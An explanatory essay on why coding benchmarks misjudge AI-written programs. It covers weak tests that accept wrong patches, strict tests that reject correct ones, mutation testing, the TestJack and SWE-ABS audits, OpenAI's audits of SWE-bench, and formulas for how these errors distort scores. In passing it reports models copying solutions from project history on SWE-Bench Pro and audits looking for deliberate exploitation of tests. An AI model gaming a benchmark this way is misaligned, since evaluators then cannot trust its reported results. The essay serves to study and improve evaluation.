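A few attempts can be worth making even when they are far too few to rank generators. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored the programs by how accurately they ranked late flights above punctual ones. Scores typically varied more between attempts by the same pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. Ranking the agents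 reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 attempts by each. But making three attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules on using the data, and keeping the best of the rest reliably produced a better program than a single attempt.

For some tasks, one success is enough. Wang gives the example of an important open problem in mathematics, where nobody would object to a sample size of one. If the thousandth attempt produces a correct proof, the 999 failures affect only the cost.

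## Wrong programs that pass: gaps in what the tests check

Running more trials makes a pass rate more precise, but it doesn't catch a wrong program that the tests accept, because they will accept it every time. One HumanEval task asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a ChatGPT program that finds and sorts the shared elements but then converts them to a Python set, which has no guaranteed order. The program passed because HumanEval's tests for this task use small numbers such as 2, 3 and 4, which happen to come out of a set in ascending order. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the program returns the numbers in the wrong order.

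### How much passing tests can prove

Suppose a program gives wrong results for a fraction f of the inputs its users give it, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same use. The chance that the program passes all n tests is (1 − f)^n. When f is large, such luck is unlikely, so n passes put an upper limit on f. At 95% confidence, the limit is the value of f for which a program would pass all n tests only 5% of the time:

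```
(1 − f)^n = 0.05
f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

After 8 passes, about the number of tests in a typical HumanEval task, the failure rate could still be as high as 31%. After 764 passes, it could be as high as 0.4%. After n passes, the upper limit is roughly 3/n when n is large, so it never reaches zero. Showing that a program fails on fewer than one input in a million would take about three million passing tests.

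This formula assumes that tests are drawn at random from real use, which is not how benchmark tests are made. An author picks a few examples by hand, or a developer writes tests around one reported bug. Ten tests on similar inputs tend to pass or fail together, so they give less information than ten independent ones. However, one well-chosen boundary case can reveal a fault that hundreds of random inputs would miss. The true limit could therefore be higher or lower than the formula gives. For a large application, even defining a random input is hard, because the program's behaviour also depends on its settings, files and database contents.

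The formula also assumes that someone chose the program before running the tests. Suppose a generator writes 100 programs that each fail on 31% of inputs. About five of them will pass eight random tests by luck, so anyone who picks a program because it passed will almost certainly end up with a wrong one.

### Plausible patches in program repair

Researchers met this problem before language models could write useful code. Early systems for *automated program repair* tried many small changes to a faulty program until one passed the tests. Two studies in 2015 found that such patches were often wrong, one by Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard and the other, *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, by Smith, Barr, Le Goues and Brun. Researchers now call a patch *plausible* if it passes the tests and *correct* if it fixes the bug. They say that a plausible but wrong patch *overfits* the tests.

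Language models produce such patches too. In *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair*, Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues (2025) used a language model to repair bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java programs. In one task, a library has to turn text into a number. The correct fix produces a whole number unless the text has a decimal point. The only number in the relevant tests is 4.5, so a patch that turned every number into a decimal passed. The system found plausible patches for 75 of 257 bugs, but after reading some of them, Chandramohan and colleagues concluded that a person still has to check each patch before using it.

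### Coverage and mutation testing

Programmers look for gaps in a test suite by measuring its *coverage*, the share of the program that runs during the tests. *Line coverage* counts the lines that run at least once. *Branch coverage* counts the outcomes of each decision, so an `if` statement has two branches, one for a true condition and one for a false condition. The function below charges 5 for children under 12 and 10 for everyone else.

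```
def fare(age):
    price = 10
    if age < 12:
        price = 5
    return price
```

A test that checks whether `fare(8)` returns 5 runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is only 50%, because the condition is never false. Adding a test that checks whether `fare(30)` returns 10 raises branch coverage to 100%.

Coverage measures which code the tests ran, not whether they checked the result. A test could call `fare(8)` and `fare(30)` and ignore what they return, and branch coverage would still be 100%. *Mutation testing* measures whether the tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests *kill* a mutant if at least one of them fails. A mutant that passes them all has *survived*, which usually means that the tests leave some behaviour unchecked.

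| Mutant | Tests for ages 8 and 30 | Tests for ages 8, 12 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| `price = 6` instead of `price = 5` | killed | killed |
| `age > 12` instead of `age < 12` | killed | killed |
| `age <= 12` instead of `age < 12` | survives | killed |
| `age <= 11` instead of `age < 12` | survives | survives |

The mutant with `age <= 12` charges the wrong fare only at age 12, so it survives two tests that have full branch coverage. The mutant with `age <= 11` survives every test because it behaves the same as the original for whole-number ages. It is an *equivalent mutant*, so its survival doesn't reveal a gap in the tests. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a person or a language model has to judge the doubtful ones.

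In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied mutation testing to SWE-bench Verified by altering each task's gold patch in two ways. Fixed rules, such as swapping `>` and `>=`, produced mutants that passed the tests in 50 of the 500 tasks. GPT-5-mini, asked for plausible but slightly wrong versions of the patch, produced them in 380. Together the two methods found surviving mutants in 385 tasks, or 77%. A language model helped to filter out equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the gold patch, so this figure may include some tasks where the only surviving mutants were harmless.

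To find out why mutants survived, two of the researchers studied 77 of the affected tasks by hand. In 43 of them the tests tried too few inputs, and in 15 they never ran some part of the changed code. In 13 they ran the code but checked its result too weakly. In the other 6 they missed effects that depend on the environment, such as a setting that already has a value.

A wrong patch can pass when no test runs part of the code, as happened with a task from Django. The issue required a change to how `escape()` writes special characters. Another function, `urlize()`, reads that output, so the gold patch updates both. The coding agent Trae updated only `escape()`, and its patch passed because no test ran the result through `urlize()`.

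In another Django task, the code runs, but the test doesn't check what type of object it produces. The task concerns `Paginator`, which splits a long list into pages. Looping over it should produce page objects, which other code relies on. The test converts each page to an ordinary list before comparing the contents, so mutants that return ordinary lists also pass.

Li and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini write tests to kill the surviving mutants, and got usable tests for 211 tasks. In those tasks, the original tests ran an average of only 40.8% of the lines and 41.7% of the branches in the code around the fix. The new tests raised these averages to 51.6% and 51.2%. Almost half of that code still never ran, though some of it may have had little to do with the issue.

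### Eighty times more tests for HumanEval

The ChatGPT program with the unordered set comes from EvalPlus, a 2023 project that measured how far weak tests had inflated scores on HumanEval. Liu and colleagues added tests in four steps:

1. ChatGPT read a task's reference solution and some of its existing test inputs, and wrote about 30 new inputs aimed at difficult cases.
2. A program made about 1,000 more by altering those inputs at random. It raised or lowered numbers by one, for example, and removed or repeated items in lists.
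3. The software discarded inputs that the task does not allow. For 83 of the 164 tasks, the team had written conditions for this by hand, such as n > 0.
4. The reference solution ran on each remaining input, and its output became the right answer.

"Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?" raised the average number of tests per task in the HumanEval benchmark from 9.6 to 764.1. Almost every score fell across the 26 models tested, with GPT-4 dropping from 88.4% to 76.2%. The largest relative falls were 19.3% in pass@1 under random sampling and 28.9% in pass@100. A relative fall of 19.3% would take a model from 50% to about 40%.

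Some rankings changed as well. On the original tests, ChatGPT tied with one open model, WizardCoder-CodeLlama, and beat another, Phind-CodeLlama. On the new tests, WizardCoder-CodeLlama led ChatGPT by 2 tasks out of 164, and Phind-CodeLlama led it by 6. Gaps that small could easily be due to chance, so the new order is weak evidence that either model was better than ChatGPT.

The method depends on a correct reference solution. Liu and colleagues wrote their own solution to every task, compared it with the original, and found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). One, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets. None of HumanEval's tests had revealed the mistake. EvalPlus uses the rewritten solutions.

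To make testing faster, Liu and colleagues also looked for a much smaller set of tests that would work about as well. They kept the original tests and added only enough new ones to preserve some property of the full set.

| Property preserved | Average tests per task | GPT-4's pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original HumanEval) | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Same branches run | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Same mutants killed | 11.4 | 82.9% |
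| Same wrong programs from other models caught | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full set | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Tests chosen for branch coverage caught few of the wrong programs, and those chosen by mutation testing caught more. Tests chosen using a collection of real mistakes by other models caught the most. Sixteen well-chosen tests caught nearly as many wrong programs as 764 did, so the number of tests is a poor measure of how strict a suite is.

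### Planting faults in SWE-bench's reference solutions

Most HumanEval inputs are numbers, strings or lists, so a program can generate a thousand of them quickly. A test for SWE-bench has to set up part of a real application, and researchers have turned to language models to write such tests. In *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests and looked for patches that had passed the original tests but behaved differently from the gold patch on the new ones. Two of the researchers examined each case by hand. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and in 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset. On those tasks, 15.7% and 28.4% of the passing patches, respectively, were wrong. These percentages exclude tasks where UTBoost found no weakness, so they do not describe either benchmark as a whole.

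A later system, SWE-ABS, found far more. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, illustrate the problem with a task about how Django starts the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database. The issue asks Django to use a Python function named `subprocess.run` and to pass the password in an environment variable. Environment variables can hold only text, so the gold patch converts the password to text first. The original test uses the password "secret", which is text already. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed, although they would fail if the password were stored as a number. SWE-ABS strengthens a task's tests as follows:

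1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes more tests.
2. GPT-5 looks for new tests that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes them more general. The system keeps only the tests that the gold patch passes.
3. A program works out which lines affect the changed code or depend on it. If the tests leave any of those lines unexecuted, GPT-5 writes tests to reach them.
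4. GPT-5 writes up to two mutants of the gold patch, with subtle faults that should get past the original tests.
5. Language models give three separate judgements on each mutant, and the majority decides whether it concerns the issue and whether it is equivalent to the gold patch.
6. When a faulty mutant passes all the tests, GPT-5 writes another test to kill it. When an equivalent mutant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

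Coverage could not have revealed the gap in the Django task, because the same line runs whether the password is text or a number. A mutant that leaves out the conversion would reveal it. The strengthened suite includes a test with a numeric password, and the 25 patches fail it.

The mutants were generally more useful than the coverage step. The tests from the first two steps rejected at least one passing patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised this to 198 tasks, and adding the mutants raised it to 251. In one task, Astropy, an astronomy library, was supposed to recognise the missing-data marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. One mutant recognised only "NO" and "no", but it passed the existing tests because they tried only those two forms.

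Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading entry, Trae with a model from ByteDance, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

How many of those rejections were fair depends on how well the safeguards worked. A person and the language-model judge agreed on 98 of 100 mutants. But Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests tied to the gold patch, despite the step meant to prevent this. In one task, the issue was that pytest, a testing tool, crashed when displaying certain data. The gold patch happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required that limit although the issue did not. The team corrected these tests by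 hand before computing the main results. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2% of the patches.

Even the Django example is debatable. The issue does not mention numeric passwords, and a developer who assumed passwords are always text might consider the conversion an incidental detail of the gold patch.

### Writing new tests for each submission

SWE-ABS finishes its tests before it sees any submission, so it has to guess what mistakes generators will make. *TestJack*, a system from October 2026, starts from the submission instead. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, use GPT-5.5 to audit trials that have already passed a benchmark's tests. An audit goes like this:

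1. The auditing agent sets up three copies of the project, one with the submitted program, one with the reference solution and one with no change at all. The unchanged copy shows which official tests pass without any fix.
2. The agent divides the task statement into separate requirements. For each one, it records whether the official tests check it and whether the submission meets it.
3. It examines the submission for code that the official tests never run, for signs of deliberate exploitation and for other defects.
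4. For each suspected defect, it writes a test that the submission fails and the reference solution passes.
5. A reviewing agent compares each test with the task statement and rejects any that demand something the statement does not ask for. It may not use the reference solution to decide what the task requires.

If at least one test survives this review, TestJack counts the trial as *refuted*. The task statement determines what to test, and the reference solution confirms that the test expects the right result.

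One refuted trial comes from SWE-bench Pro. The task is to make Navidrome, a music server, keep track of the image files for each album, which requires a new database column for the image paths according to the task statement. A patch by GPT-5.6 added the field to the program but never created the column, so the server had nowhere to store the paths. The official test only checks that a scan of a folder finds a file named `cover.jpg`, and it ran just 6.7% of the lines in the patch. TestJack's test caught the mistake by setting up a temporary database and checking for the column. Navidrome's own test suite would have caught it too, but the benchmark does not run those tests.

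Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing trials by recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and refuted 1,545 of them.

| Benchmark | Passing trials | Refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
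| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 refuted trials. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks. Despite DeepSWE's hand-written tests, its refutation rate was almost six times that of SWE-bench Verified. This may be partly because DeepSWE's tasks are larger and their statements contain more requirements that a generator can miss and the official tests have to cover.

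TestJack has another safeguard for requirements that the statement only implies. If more than half of the models with passing trials usually fail to meet such a requirement, Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to the statement and do not count it. This protects generators from unfair tests, but it also excuses a mistake that most of them make. The safeguard is of little use for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, because all the audited trials there came from a single model.

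The audit can also miss defects. If the reference solution doesn't do something the statement requires, it will fail any test for that requirement, and TestJack will discard the test.

None of the experiments compares the refutations with human judgement, so TestJack's error rate is unknown. Yao and colleagues compared the full audit with a cheaper version that uses the same language model but audits only a few trials per task, then runs the resulting tests on the rest. On three of the benchmarks, the cheaper version found 72.4% of the full audit's refutations at about 15% of the cost. But it refuted many more trials in total, and the full audit also refuted only 49.2% of those trials. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague task statements.

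### Different from the reference solution, or wrong?

All these methods use the reference solution in some way, but a program can differ from it without being wrong. PatchDiff, a method by You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu, looks for tests on which a passing patch and the gold patch behave differently. According to Yao and colleagues, when the three reviewed differing patches, they found only 28.6% definitely wrong. For most of the patches, they could not decide either way.

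Some tasks have no single right answer. One DeepSWE task is to add alerts to Updo, a program that monitors websites. After a failure, a site has to pass a certain number of checks in a row before Updo reports that it has recovered, and the report includes a counter of successful checks. If the site needs two, the reference solution's report shows 0, because the solution resets the counter just before it creates the report. In all seven passing trials that Yao and colleagues examined, the report showed 2. The task statement does not specify which is right, so a test that required 0 would fail seven reasonable programs.

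SWE-ABS, TestJack and the method of Li and colleagues all discard a new test if the reference solution fails it. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that this safeguard is weak. They asked coding agents to write tests for the issues in 619 tasks, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches from many different generators. GPT-5.6 had the best overall result. Its tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution in 59.3% of the tasks, but they judged every patch correctly in only 9.2%. That is a demanding standard, since a task had 133 patches on average, but the tests also did poorly on average, rejecting 88.6% of the wrong patches and accepting only 50.2% of the right ones.

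One of the tasks comes from Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a setting for default network addresses contained more than one address. GPT-5.6's test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution, as it should. But it also required an error message when the setting was empty, which the issue does not require, so it rejected a patch that had passed the official tests. The test also did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do check, and it accepted a patch that had failed them.

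These figures are themselves imperfect, because Lu and colleagues labelled a patch as right if it passed the official tests. They removed tasks whose official tests looked weak, but some wrong patches are probably still labelled right. On DeepSWE's tasks, tests written by GPT-5.6 rejected about two thirds of the patches that the official tests had accepted. The official tests may be too weak, as TestJack's results suggest, or GPT-5.6's tests may be too strict, and we cannot tell from the data how much each contributes.

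The evidence is better for SWE-bench Verified, where three of the methods give separate estimates.

| Method | Passing patches tested | Rejected | Check on the rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-ABS (Yu and colleagues) | 11,041 from 30 leaderboard entries | 19.8%, or 15.2% without the 53 problem tasks | Inspection of the new tests for all 500 tasks |
| Mutant-based tests (Li and colleagues) | about 3,850 from 10 leaderboard entries | 8.5% | Two researchers read 66 rejected patches |
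| TestJack (Yao and colleagues) | 805 from GPT-5.6 | 7.6% | Review by a language model |

The patches come from different generators, so the rates need not agree. The methods also differ in how strictly they filter their tests. Li and colleagues rewrote the gold patch in ways that leave its behaviour unchanged, for example by renaming variables, and discarded any test that failed on a rewritten version. They also had a language model remove tests that seemed tied to the gold patch. Together these steps removed 23% of the candidate tests. SWE-ABS has comparable steps, but human reviewers still found faulty tests in about a tenth of its tasks. When Yao and colleagues tried SWE-ABS on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, their full audit confirmed only half of its rejections, though the audit is not an established standard either.

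The 8.5% from Li and colleagues has the most direct support, because they read 66 of the rejected patches and found only one doubtful case. But it probably underestimates how many wrong patches pass. They also ran UTBoost on the same patches. It rejected 129 and their own tests rejected 329, but only 14 patches were on both lists. Unless most of UTBoost's rejections were mistakes, each method missed many wrong patches that the other found.

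## Right programs that fail, and what both kinds of error do to a score

One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes a program named pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a project. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in which programmers state what type of value they expect, and asks to see `a : String` in the diagram. The developer who fixed this put part of the new code in a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file loads that function by name:

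```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. A generator could give its function another name, or add no function, and still produce the diagram the user wants. Python would then stop at this line with an import error and run none of the tests in the file. Because the harness counts a missing test as failed, the submission would fail even the tests that never use `get_annotation`.

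A right program can also fail because the tests cover more than the task statement does. In a task from SymPy, the algebra library, the function `nthroot_mod` has to find every x for which xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The task statement contains only one issue, which is that the function misses the answer x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues, and one of its changes made the function work when p is not prime. Its tests cover all three issues. According to OpenAI, models often made the fix described and then failed the tests for the other two.

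OpenAI first called these faults *narrow tests* and *wide tests*, and later renamed them *overly strict tests* and *underspecified prompts*. The name *underspecified prompts* places the fault in the statement instead of the tests. A benchmark builder could repair the SymPy task either by adding the two missing issues to the statement or by deleting the tests for them.

Neither fault matters much in the project the tests came from, but both become problems when a benchmark uses the tests to judge other solutions. Developers know what the functions in their own change are called. Testing a helper function directly is often good practice because it shows exactly where a bug is, and a colleague who later renames the function can update the test too. A pull request can also deal with several related issues at once, after a long discussion between its author and the project's maintainers.

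### The hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified

Many such faults got past the 2024 screening of SWE-bench Verified. For the audit it published in February 2026, OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task separately, and another team checked every problem they reported.

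They found serious defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too narrow in 49 of these tasks and too wide in 26, and the remaining 7 had other problems. OpenAI judged that the defects made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable model or person.

The 59.4% is the rate among the hard tasks only. Unfair tests make a model more likely to keep failing a task, so the rate in the rest of the benchmark is probably much lower. If the 362 unaudited tasks had no defects, the overall rate would be 16.4% (82 of 500). Epoch AI did its own analysis of SWE-bench Verified and called the error rate relatively low, which fits 16% better than 59%.

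Choosing tasks this way also made the audit a poor check for false passes. If a test suite accepted almost anything, o3 would have passed it consistently, so the task would not have been among the 138.

### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI maintains, has larger tasks but also takes them from the histories of existing projects. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, according to its paper, *SWE-Bench Pro*. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks.

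An automatic filter checked the task statements, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times, and could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real omission from one that a careful programmer could fill in. A researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other review, five software engineers examined each task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

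OpenAI sorted the defects into four kinds. Three of them mainly cause right programs to fail.

| Defect | What is wrong | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require implementation details that the statement leaves open | False fails |
| Underspecified prompt | The statement omits a requirement that the tests check and a reader could not reasonably infer | False fails |
| Misleading prompt | The statement points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False fails |
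| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False passes |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the Open Library project in which the instructions contradicted the hidden test. The instructions specified one space in a piece of text and the test required two, so a program that followed the instructions would fail.

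The two reviews are not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming their own view of a task and before choosing a label. They disagreed most with the agents about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not selected. Since the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, it may have missed tasks with weak tests that nearly every attempt passed.

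OpenAI did not name a replacement when it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, as The Decoder notes. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) objects that OpenAI never published its verdicts on individual tasks after either audit. Without those verdicts, other researchers cannot remove the broken tasks and recalculate old scores. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail that includes the results of such audits, the hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on the sound tasks.

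### Datacurve's audit and DeepSWE

OpenAI counted broken tasks, but to work out how far a score is off, we need to know how often the tests give the wrong result for a program. Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE, estimated this in May 2026. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve took 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each program solved the task, and Datacurve compared its judgements with the test results.

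| Benchmark | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Datacurve rounds the SWE-Bench Pro rates to 8% and 25%. In one false fail, the human developer had reorganised a private helper function. An agent put the same logic directly into the code that needed it, which worked, but the tests failed because they tried to import the helper.

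Datacurve had a commercial interest in this result because it was promoting a rival benchmark, but it has published its tasks, the agents' attempts and its harness, so others can check the work. Each benchmark had 900 trials, with ten configurations attempting each of 30 tasks three times. However, all 30 trials of a task face the same tests and may fail for the same reason. In the worst case, the 24% is based on only 30 independent observations and has a standard error of about 8 points.

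The language-model judge is a bigger uncertainty, since nobody reports checking its verdicts against those of human reviewers. The TestJack audit also used language models but reached a very different result for DeepSWE. Its refutations cut the success rate from 45.7% to 25.8%. If they are right, and the tests rejected no right programs, DeepSWE's tests accepted about 27% of the wrong programs, some ninety times Datacurve's figure. The two audits covered different models, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. TestJack backed each refutation with a failed test, so its figure deserves more weight, though it could also be wrong.

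Datacurve's low rate of false fails is more plausible, because DeepSWE's tests check only what a program does and, according to Datacurve, ignore the names and structure of its code. But Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran all 113 reference solutions through their own tests, and some failed. At first they all did, because a piece of software was missing from Kim's computer. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when run alone. The cause could be a defective task, a flaky test or a change in the environment. Until someone finds it, a failure on those four tasks is weak evidence that a program is wrong.

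### What laboratories report now

By September 2026, SWE-bench scores had disappeared from some of the main announcements. The coding results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1, two versions of FrontierCode 1.1, a set of internal tasks about moving databases and an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, but no SWE-bench score of any kind.

Anthropic changed more slowly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, still has a section on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and two related benchmarks. In September, its *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) gave a score of 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as its evidence of coding ability. Franzen (2026) names the same benchmark for the larger model in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*.

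In June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because some models had copied the solution from the project's history. The Decoder reports that this substitution alone raised OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the leading entry has 70 points and four others have about 67.

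DeepSWE no longer separates the leading models well. In May, VentureBeat reported scores from 0% to 70% and a 14-point lead for GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's September table, all six models score between 67.4% and 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same six models score between 19.1% and 57.9%.

Internal benchmarks such as OpenAI's database tasks are less likely than public ones to have their solutions in a model's training data. But as Ganhotra points out, nobody outside the company can check them, so their rates of false passes and false fails are unknown.

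### How the two errors change a score

Let p be the share of a generator's programs that are right, a the share of wrong programs that pass, and b the share of right programs that fail. The passes then consist of the right programs that the tests accept and the wrong ones they miss:

```
observed rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a
```

With Datacurve's rates for SWE-Bench Pro, a = 0.085 and b = 0.24, a generator with a true success rate of 60% would have an observed score of 49%. Of 1,000 programs, 600 are right and 456 of those pass. The other 400 are wrong and 34 of those pass, which makes 490 passes in total.

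The two errors push the score in opposite directions. They cancel when p, the generator's true share of correct programs, equals a/(a + b), which is about 26% here. The tests overstate that share when it is below this point and understate it when it is above.

| True success rate | Observed score | Share of passing programs that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 32% |
| 26% | 26% | 76% |
| 50% | 42% | 90% |
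| 60% | 49% | 93% |
| 90% | 69% | 99% |
| 100% | 76% | 100% |

The formula can also be written as a + p(1 − a − b), so the measured difference between two generators is the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − b. With these rates the factor is 0.675, and a true lead of 10 points is measured as less than 7. If the noise stays the same, detecting the smaller lead takes about 2.2 times as many runs. Test errors may therefore be one reason why leading models had such similar scores on SWE-Bench Pro.

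These calculations treat Datacurve's figures as error rates among wrong programs and among right ones. VentureBeat describes them that way, but also writes that the tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of all trials. These statements cannot both be true, because the overall error rate would have to lie between the two rates, 8.5% and 24%. The figure of a third seems to come from adding them, which would be correct only if both were shares of all trials. In that case the tests would be worse than the table suggests. If 60% of the programs were right, the tests would have rejected 40% of the right programs and accepted 21% of the wrong ones, and the observed score would be 44.5%.

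### Picking one passing program out of many

The last column of the table matters to anyone who plans to use a program because it passed. When half of a generator's programs are right, a passing one is right 90% of the time. When only one in twenty is right, the figure falls to 32% with the same tests. A pass multiplies the odds that a program is right by (1 − b)/a, or about 9, so odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1 and odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19.

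People often generate many programs and keep one that passes the tests. They have the most reason to do this on hard tasks, where right programs are rare. Suppose a generator writes 20 programs for a task it solves 5% of the time.

| | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one program passes the tests | 92% |
| At least one program is right | 64% |
| The user picks a passing program and it is right | 29% |

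A benchmark with these tests would report a pass@20 of 92%, when the true figure is 64%. A user who chose a program by these tests would get a right one only 29% of the time, though that is much better than the 5% for a single program chosen without tests. Generating more programs would hardly help. With 1,000, at least one would almost certainly pass, but a passing program would still have only a 32% chance of being right.

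The example assumes that each wrong program has the same chance of passing the tests. In real benchmarks, these errors are concentrated in particular tasks. If the tests for a task never check a certain feature, nearly every program without that feature will pass, and choosing among the passing programs is no more likely to yield one with the feature than choosing at random. On other tasks the tests may catch every mistake. A user can't tell from the average rate of 8.5% which kind of task they have.

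False fails are also concentrated in particular tasks, where they can make the search worse than useless. With the pylint tests, a search for a passing program will keep rejecting correct programs until a program happens to define `get_annotation`.

### Why stricter tests can make a score worse

Every added test can reject right programs as well as wrong ones. To see how large both effects can be, suppose a benchmark required programs to pass two test suites, each with Datacurve's error rates, and that the suites' errors were independent.

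| | One suite | Both suites |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that pass | 8.5% | 0.7% |
| Right programs that fail | 24% | 42% |
| Observed score when the true rate is 60% | 49% | 35% |
| Chance that a passing program is right, when one in twenty is | 32% | 81% |

The second suite is much better for choosing a program to use, because someone who needs only one good program can discard many right ones as long as the generator can write more. It is worse for measuring the generator, because an evaluator has to count every right program that fails the tests as a failure, which lowers a score that was already too low.

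Real test suites share some of their mistakes, so the effects would usually be smaller, but they do occur, as in the SWE-ABS tests that were tied to the gold patch. Loosening a test has the opposite risk. If the pylint tests checked only the finished diagram and not `get_annotation`, they would accept any sound design. But they would miss a fault that shows up only in diagrams they don't draw, which a direct test of the helper function might catch.

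Reducing both errors takes better tests, not just more or fewer of them. A benchmark builder can test what a user would see and, as FrontierCode's makers did, try the tests on unusual correct solutions and deliberately wrong ones.

A fuller statement also prevents false fails, because a generator told to write `get_annotation` can fairly be failed for leaving it out. But it also changes the task, since deciding how to organise the code is part of a programmer's job. Length alone does not make a test fair. According to VentureBeat, SWE-Bench Pro's statements average 4,614 characters for a solution that adds about 120 lines, while DeepSWE's average 2,158 characters for 668 lines. Even so, many SWE-Bench Pro tasks had statements that did not match their tests.

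### How a model can score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

In the eight months before OpenAI's July audit, the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. R&D World (2026) also lists 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. With Datacurve's rates, the formula for test errors gives even a perfect generator a score of only 76%, and a generator that scored 80.3% would need 106% of its programs to be right.

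Some broken tasks are easier than they should be because their tests have low coverage and let incomplete programs pass. These tasks don't fully explain a score of 80.3%, which means about 144 failures in 731 tasks. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. Even if every failure was on a broken task, the model must have passed at least 56 of the first group or 105 of the second. Low coverage was the main problem in about 30 tasks in the first group and 69 in the second. The model therefore passed at least 26 or 36 tasks whose main defect should have made them harder.

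The real number is probably higher, because the model must have failed some sound tasks. If it solved 95% of the sound tasks, it would have had to pass 46% of the broken ones to reach 80.3%.

The same thing is clearer on SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on the benchmark, according to R&D World, which leaves 22 or 23 failures. It must therefore have passed at least 59 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible.

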